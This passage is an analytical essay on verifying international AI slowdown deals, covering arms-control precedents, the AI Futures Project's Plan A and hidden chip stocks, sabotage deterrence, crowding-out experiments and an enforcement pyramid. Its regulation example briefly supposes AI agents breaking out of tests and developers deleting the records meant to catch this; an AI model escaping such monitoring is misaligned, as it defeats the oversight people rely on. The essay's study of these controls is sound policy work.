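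People who left the Soviet biological weapons programme revealed its full scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had thought. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and denied everything, but the visitors still saw enough to be suspicious. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year, two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed.

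A large secret programme can go unexposed for years. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff, many of whom knew only their own part of it, and 17 years passed between the signing of the treaty and Pasechnik's defection. Soviet scientists who spoke out risked much more than the career that an employee risks by reporting an AI company to a Californian regulator. A plan that relies on whistleblowers is therefore weakest in the countries that are hardest for outsiders to observe.

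Alibek later said he had believed the Americans were secretly cheating too. They had in fact given up their offensive programme, starting in 1969. Inspections might have stopped some of the Soviet work, and might also have removed one of the excuses for it.

### Treaties with inspectors

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data on where their missiles and bombers were.

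Nuclear forces are also easier to check. Silos, submarines and bombers are large, and many are visible by satellite. A few hidden warheads would have been hard to find but would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with 1,550 each, so inspectors only had to catch large-scale cheating. A small hidden stock matters more with biological weapons, because a biologist can keep a sample in a freezer and grow more later.

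Treaties with inspections also fail, but often openly. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, international inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, but the United States left in 2018 because its new president didn't want the deal.

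Disputes over cheating can arise after a treaty's inspections end. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections continued until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### A plan meant to work without trust

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. It is separate from Greenblatt's Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its advice as slowing everything down. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

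Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains the central idea in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth having even if the other side is trying as hard as it can to cheat. This is the replacement test with an adversarial party, and the writers built the plan around passing it. The main steps are:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories can make them, so auditors can watch where each chip goes.
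2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. All these chips go into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side can send auditors and install monitoring equipment.
4. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

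Companies would also have to publish their research methods, though not their model weights. This would make unsafe work easier to spot and give companies less reason to race for a better algorithm, since their rivals would soon have it too.

The equipment sounds affordable, but much of it doesn't exist yet. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

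Friedman also disputes the word "trustless", because each government would still have to trust the initial declarations of chip numbers, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. He is right that some trust remains, but a government can test hardware and send its own inspectors, and it has no similar way to check a rival's good intentions.

### What could a cheat do with 1.5% of the chips?

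Plan A assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. Alexander reports the project's estimate that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage this way. If so, the plan can survive cheating as long as its own work is completed first. The plan is meant to turn a weakest-link problem into one where the total matters.

The 1.5% figure is a simplification. A reader quotes the supplement on covert projects in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the team. The supplement gives an 80% chance that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States finding unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

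In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, another reader asked why a secret project would need 14 years to do one year of work. The deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, but in the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project seems to need until about 2044.

The reply was that the secret project has far fewer chips. In that branch, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that an open race would use.

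How long that delays the cheat depends on how strongly computing power affects progress. As a crude calculation, suppose an open race with 100 million H100-equivalents would take one more year, and the cheat's stock of chips never grows. If progress is proportional to computing power, the cheat needs 200 years. If progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the cheat needs about 14 years (√200).

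| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Years, if progress is proportional to computing power | Years, if proportional to its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 8 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 33 | 6 |

The project's own model is much more detailed than this, and the first row's match with 2044 may be a coincidence. But the table shows how much the conclusion depends on two uncertain numbers. The branch that runs to about 2044 gives China only a sixth of the 1.5% that Alexander describes. With the full 1.5% and diminishing returns, the cheat could finish in about six years, well before 2040.

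The secret project can speed up its work by reading everything the open ones publish. Plan A therefore aims to get most of its progress from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a cheat can copy only the algorithms. The project may not stay secret, however. The team expects that a project of this size would probably be found during the 2030s, and that by 2040 reliable lie detectors and better monitoring would show whether one exists. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, puts the chance of good enough lie detection arriving in time at about 70%. Its writer became more nervous about secret projects while reading the plan, because the case against them rests on plausible guesses about how much computing power they would need.

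*Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". It also says that such projects become much more worrying if the deal starts late, after AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Past smuggling gives a partial check on Plan A's estimate of the share of chips it would miss. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those. The rest, about 1.6% of the world's stock, is close to Plan A's estimate, though the factories were not under joint control at the time. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, the same 660,000 would be 0.3% of them. So Plan A's estimate looks reasonable if smuggling has slowed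 since 2025 and too low if it has grown along with the industry.

A small hidden stock of chips would be enough to cheat if somebody discovered an algorithm that could build superintelligence with modest hardware. One participant in the launch discussion thought this unlikely, since about 90% of past improvements in algorithms depended on having a lot of computing power. Another proposed much tighter limits on publishing, with Chinese officials working in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs. A third pointed out that both governments would then know the efficient method, and each could run it in secret. The deal would then hold only if both feared their own AI enough to leave it switched off.

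### Wise by stipulation

In Plan A, China behaves as the writers think it really would, which includes cheating when cheating benefits it. But the United States is, in Alexander's words, "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat". It sees the danger in time, offers a fair deal and makes only good decisions for more than a decade.

The project assumes compliance because it wrote the scenario as advice to Americans, and advice that assumed they would ignore it would be useless. Kokotajlo told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. He also defends the format, which he discussed as "scenario scrutiny" on a Lawfare podcast, because writing out a policy year by year exposes gaps that a list of principles would hide. Rawls assumed strict compliance for a similar reason, to work out what justice requires before asking who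 will obey.

Friedman replies that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy depends on. He calls the result an "aspirational design exercise". He thinks Washington is least likely to accept the very concessions that would bring China into a deal, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that kept America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that American presidents can't order a deal on their own, since companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and a treaty needs the Senate's approval.

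In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi (2026) answers the objection that America would never carry out the plan with "Not with that attitude", and tells the objectors to come up with an alternative. That is a fair reply to people who only sneer, but it doesn't address how likely the plan is to work. Zvi also reports that Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the scenario, called it selectively optimistic because readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, pointed to a supplement that lists them.

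A reader in the launch discussion observed that the scenario distinguishes between the American president, Congress and several companies, but mostly treats China as a single actor. The deal might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening the leaders who would have to sign it. Someone replied that without a deal those leaders would lose the race to the United States and possibly be killed. That is a good reason for them to want some deal, but perhaps not one that lets foreign inspectors into their data centres.

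The plan still needs goodwill from the United States. An indifferent American government might never offer the deal while it was ahead, or might leave once leaving looked advantageous. Secret American cheating is less of a problem, because Chinese inspectors would be in American data centres too. Even the estimate of what China could hide assumes "competent US execution" of the plan. If American officials are slow or careless about tracing chips, the hidden share grows, even if none of them wants it to.

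The project doesn't expect the plan to go smoothly. According to Friedman, individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Friedman also cites the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. At that rate, a five-year deal would have a 28% chance of failing. The plan relies mainly on time to protect against an unsafe superintelligence, but its main political risk also comes from how long the agreement has to last.

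Kokotajlo has since moved slightly closer to his critics. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects the regulation to slow Chinese developers too, because they build heavily on American progress. Acting first would also give China some evidence of American sincerity before anyone had to sign an agreement.

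### Deterrence by sabotage

Another approach requires little agreement between rivals. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed an approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that rushes towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, at worst, by bombing a data centre. If every state expects sabotage, none gains much by rushing.

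The threat of sabotage works on indifferent and adversarial governments, since it relies only on their fear of losing the project. But when the prize is large, sabotage has to be very likely to succeed to deter them. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a government, and losing the project to sabotage is worth -20. The government will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 83%. A rival also can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so the threat doesn't solve the problem of secret cheating.

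Responding to suspected cheating requires sound judgement from people under great pressure. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is running a dangerous secret project. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time if there is one, and 10% of the time if there isn't. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the project is real is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless target about two times out of three, and might start a war by doing so. Inspections would help, because a government that can inspect a suspicious site has less reason to attack it.

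Plan A includes a version of the same threat. If the deal fails, both sides would have far more chips than when it began, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", and a renewed race would go much faster. Under the plan, each side should therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal, which would return both roughly to where they started. Hendrycks complained in the launch discussion that the scenario hadn't credited his paper, and the project agreed to cite it.

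To make the threat believable, some data centres would sit where the other side could easily reach them. Friedman describes Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and objects that the plan treats both countries as convenient sites. Zvi quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to it. Friedman's more serious objection is that easily destroyed data centres put pressure on each side to act first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, so neither side has to hurry. In a crisis, each government might want to strike or seize the data centres before the other did, and a false alarm could be enough to make one of them act.

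### What the United States and China have put in writing

Actual talks between the United States and China have not come close to this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

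The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

So neither government has promised anything that the other could catch it breaking. An incident channel is still useful between governments that distrust each other, because it lets them ask about a suspicious event before reacting. It also resembles the start of the slower route Friedman prefers, in which hotlines, notifications and limited access to declared civilian data centres come long before any grand bargain.

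Kokotajlo's model is more ambitious. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A would look more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like signing a treaty and going home. American and Soviet officials were in constant contact about supplies and invasions, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. But both governments could see the German army, and each knew roughly how much of the fighting the other was doing.

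## What does it cost to assume bad intentions?

Inspectors, chip audits and data centres that a rival could easily destroy protect a plan against cheats. They also take money and time, and they show honest parties that they aren't trusted. If people who feel distrusted behave worse, a plan designed to guard against cheats could lead some honest parties to cheat.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with the children of those who were late. In 1998 the economists Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pickups at ten private centres for 20 weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. At the start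 of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, which stayed high after the fine was removed. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but felt free to buy it once it had a price. They may then have kept treating it as a service when the price fell to zero. Economists call it *crowding out* when a payment or penalty displaces a moral reason for doing the same thing.

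The other possible explanation is that parents had feared the centre would expel their child if they were often late, since the contract didn't say what would happen. When the centre introduced a small fine instead, they could infer that nothing worse would follow, and dropping the fine didn't bring back the fear. This explanation doesn't involve morals, because perfectly selfish parents would have behaved the same way. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't rule out either explanation.

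If the first explanation is right, a fine may weaken the conscience of a benign AI developer. If the second is right, a small fine shows an indifferent developer how little it has to fear, and the remedy is a heavier penalty.

The doubling was also less alarming than it sounds, because most parents still came on time. The six centres had about 34 children each, and late pickups rose from roughly 5% of all pickups to 10%.

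A French town later got the opposite result. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. It charged more for longer delays and to richer parents, and it could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen. The study had no unfined centres for comparison, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but the result suggests that the design of a penalty matters a good deal.

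### Bowles's case against designing for knaves

The economist Samuel Bowles thinks the danger goes well beyond day care. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (2008), he reviews 41 experiments and argues against Hume's advice to design rules for knaves, citing the economist Bruno Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves. In most of the experiments, incentives weakened people's existing moral motives, whereas economists usually assume that incentives simply add to them.

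In one experiment, rural Colombians who depended on local forests played a game about sharing a forest. Each player gained by taking more, but the group did best if everyone took little. At first, players took an amount about halfway between the selfish amount and the best amount for the group. The experimenters then let members of some groups talk to each other, without making binding promises, and those groups took less. Other groups faced inspections and a fine too small to make full restraint worthwhile. These players complied closely at first, but by the last three rounds they were taking almost as much as purely selfish players would.

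In another experiment, an "employee" chose how much to produce, at a cost to himself and for the benefit of an "employer". The employer could leave the choice to him or set a minimum. Employees produced less on average when the employer set a minimum, and more than half of them then produced only the minimum. Employers who set the lowest available minimum earned half as much as those who set none. Most employees said afterwards that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

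A safety law could have the same effect. A developer that runs 50 tests because it is worried about its models might run only 10 once the law requires 10, especially if its managers come to see testing as a legal matter.

Bowles does not conclude that governments should give up incentives. In a third experiment, an investor sent money to a partner, asked for a certain amount back, and could threaten a fine if the partner returned less. The threat reduced what partners returned by 8% when the investor asked for an equal share of the gains, and by 38% when the investor asked for most of them. Penalties also tend to work better when they come from peers who don't profit from them. An AI agreement that looked like an American attempt to keep China behind would probably cause more resentment than one with the same inspections and fairer terms.

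Later work supports a weaker version of Bowles's claim. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and still found crowding out more common than crowding in, but concluded that well-designed fines and subsidies can largely avoid it. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports that rewards increased good behaviour in most field studies. Blood donors, for instance, gave no less after a reward ended than before it began. In India, a scheme that monitored teachers and rewarded attendance reduced their absences, and the improvement lasted after the scheme ended.

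The forest result has not held up as a general rule either. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experimental games with 2,894 people who use natural resources. On average, payments increased conservation and did no lasting damage after they stopped, though the researchers doubt how well such games predict behaviour outside them. Small payments can still backfire, as *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) found among students who collected donations for charity.

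Much of the newer evidence concerns rewards, which people are less likely than fines to take as an accusation. But when researchers described the day-care case to people in an online survey, respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. These answers are weaker evidence than the actual behavior of the parents in Haifa. Together, the studies suggest that crowding out is real but avoidable, and that it is most likely when a penalty is small, one-sided or insulting.

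### Why a few free riders can spoil cooperation

Most people are neither completely selfless nor completely selfish. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment with 44 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 but the giver got back only 0.4. If all four gave everything, each would end up with 32 instead of 20, but a student could earn even more by giving nothing while the others gave everything.

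The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing no matter what the others gave. Another 14% gave more as the others' average rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The rest followed no clear pattern.

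A single free rider can spoil cooperation. Suppose three conditional cooperators play repeatedly with one free rider, who gives nothing. The cooperators each give 12 tokens in the first round, then match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. Each cooperator sees two people give 12 and one give 0, an average of 8, so each gives 8 in the second round. They give 5.3 in the third round and only 1.6 by the sixth. The cooperators have not become selfish, but someone who saw only the sixth round would take all four players for free riders.

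The best argument for enforcement that a defender of good intentions can make is that the cooperators would go on giving 12 if a rule forced the free rider to match them. Bowles describes students at Hokkaido University in Japan who cooperated more once they knew that free riders would be punished, although their own incentives had not changed. Penalties for selfish people can therefore encourage well-meaning people to cooperate, provided the well-meaning people see the penalties as protection.

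If cooperators wrongly believe that one member is contributing nothing, they will cut their own contributions as quickly as they would with a real free rider. Plans for AI therefore need a way to expose false accusations as well as real free riders.

### From students to companies and states

If 30% of AI companies were free riders, the chance that a group of six contained none would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. But nobody should expect frontier developers to resemble students in Zurich, because the people who run them are few and unusual, answer to investors, and face competitors.

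A little evidence comes from organisations. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that fines meant to shorten hospital stays in Norway lengthened them, while an English policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame greatly shortened stays. They also describe how the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year in December 2001. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Similarly, Short and Toffel found that American factories that promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise if they made it without an explicit threat.

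Assuming that a company has bad intentions can insult its staff. A safety researcher who does extra tests out of concern may stop if the legal department starts treating every result as evidence for a future lawsuit. An indifferent company has no such concern to lose, so a penalty can only make it more careful, unless the penalty is so small that it reassures the company. Suppose a strict rule leads each indifferent developer to run eight more tests and each benign one to run four fewer. The rule then increases total testing only if more than a third of developers are indifferent. These numbers are invented, but planners do need a rough idea of how many developers are indifferent before they choose how suspicious to be.

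There is even less evidence about governments. Inspections probably offend less when both sides accept them, as under New START, because neither country has to admit to being the suspect.

### Racing because the other side might

Distrust between governments could do much more harm than a few skipped tests. Many people in the United States argue that the country should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, since the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's.

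They first set out the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, then revise the payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff in the racers' view | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the payoff when both countries race is lower because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. For example, AI might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Faster development also leaves safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. Racing alone is worth less because the other country can steal the leading model or sabotage the project, so a lead may not bring domination. Mutual restraint is worth more because cooperating countries can share safety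 research and reduce the risk of war. The result is an assurance game, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that when one country races, its rival has more reason to fear domination and may conclude that mutual restraint was never possible. Belief in a race can therefore cause one. In their view there was no race yet in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many strong models were free to download. That description has become dated, because by mid-2026 the United States was applying export controls to finished models.

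The best reply from advocates of racing is that the rival may race regardless. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and a country that held back would face it without any control over the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A country that wrongly trusts its rival may not get a second chance, whereas one that wrongly races can still offer a deal later, from a stronger position. Advocates of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down may also delay safety work.

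Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, and they think nobody can be that certain. How much a country's restraint has to influence its rival for holding back to be the better choice depends on the payoffs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival holds back if the country races. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth 1.2 on average, and holding back is better if it raises that chance above 24%. With the racers' payoffs, racing is worth 2.2, and the threshold is 73%. The revised numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the gap between them explains why people who agree about China's likely behaviour can still disagree about racing.

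Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is weakest on how to reach an agreement. They don't estimate how likely cooperation is, and they concede that without cooperation, racing may be one of the few ways for a country to protect itself. Their case therefore supports offering a verified deal early better than it supports slowing down alone and hoping rivals follow. They also want verification and penalties, so the cooperation they propose doesn't require either government to trust the other's intentions.

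### Why others may distrust the safety community

Yudkowsky resented the question "Friendly to who?", but people outside AI safety have good reason to ask it. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members want the power for. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, prefer to hire people who share their worries, recruit students, and try to keep research and model weights from being published.

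Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups because it focuses on results, feels great urgency, and concentrates on a small elite. He does not accuse its members of selfishness. But outsiders can't see motives, and a sincere group that wants control of AI to prevent a disaster looks much like a group that just wants control. People therefore tend to judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo considers this habit a useful defence because arguments are often excuses for taking power. He thinks it caused some of the backlash against the community, including the movement for open-source AI.

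His claim is open to several objections. He offers no measurement to support the comparison with other advocacy groups, and much of what he lists is ordinary campaigning. He admits that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. Keeping a dangerous model's weights secret also makes them harder to steal, whatever the motive. One reader drew nearly the opposite lesson and suggested that the community get better at winning power struggles, even though that would be uncooperative. Avoiding power may also leave it to less careful people.

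That last objection has some merit, but an adversarial actor would also make it. Ngo recommends that the community do more to inform the public and to prevent any group from gaining too much control. He also warns people against believing that it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well, because that belief tempts them to control everyone who might spoil their plan. Each attempt provokes more resistance, which seems to justify more control.

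The replacement test also applies to a safety organisation that asks for the power to stop other people's models. The organisation should be able to explain what would happen if its own leaders were indifferent or adversarial. It will be easier to trust if it proposes rules that also bind itself and lets someone it didn't choose enforce them.

### Starting with persuasion

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, law professor Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite suggested a way to avoid guessing at motives. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if a company fails to cooperate. They drew this as an *enforcement pyramid*, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there.

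Suppose the law requires AI developers to record everything their AI agents do during tests, so that inspectors can tell whether an agent has broken out. An inspector finds that company C has no records for 5% of its tests. The regulator could respond as follows:

1. **Persuasion.** The inspector asks what happened and explains why the records matter. If a software bug is to blame, C fixes it and the case ends.
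2. **Warning.** A month later the records are still incomplete, so the regulator sends a formal letter with a deadline.
3. **Civil penalty.** C misses the deadline. If incomplete recording saves C $10 million a month and inspectors catch it half the time, the fine has to exceed $20 million for each month they catch.
4. **Criminal penalty.** Inspectors discover that managers ordered staff to delete records, and prosecutors charge them.
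5. **Suspension.** C has to stop testing new models until outsiders run its recording system.
6. **Revocation.** C loses its licence to train frontier models.

A benign C would probably comply at the first level, persuasion. An indifferent C would comply once the fine exceeded what it saved by not complying, and the regulator might have to revoke an adversarial C's licence. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which kind of company C is, because it can judge from C's responses. If C improves, the regulator goes back to persuasion, so C has a reason to cooperate even after a bad start.

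The upper levels also make the lower ones more effective. The parents in Haifa could conclude that a small fine was the worst they would face, but C would know that the regulator could go much further. The White House Accord has only the lowest level.

The pyramid depends on the regulator detecting violations and on society surviving them. An adversarial C that forged complete records would stay at the bottom level indefinitely. And if the first violation is irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons, the regulator learns that C is adversarial too late to act on it. Suppose C commits five violations before the regulator reaches a level that stops it. The chance of at least one irreversible disaster is about 5% if each violation has a 1% chance of causing one, and 83% if each has a 30% chance.

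Persuasion is therefore a reasonable first response to missing records, late reports and other small failures, which do little damage and reveal a lot about a company. It is a poor way to handle steps that nobody can undo, so a developer should need permission before taking one, however good its track record. This will delay some honest companies, but if the same check applies to everyone, none of them has much reason to take it as an accusation.
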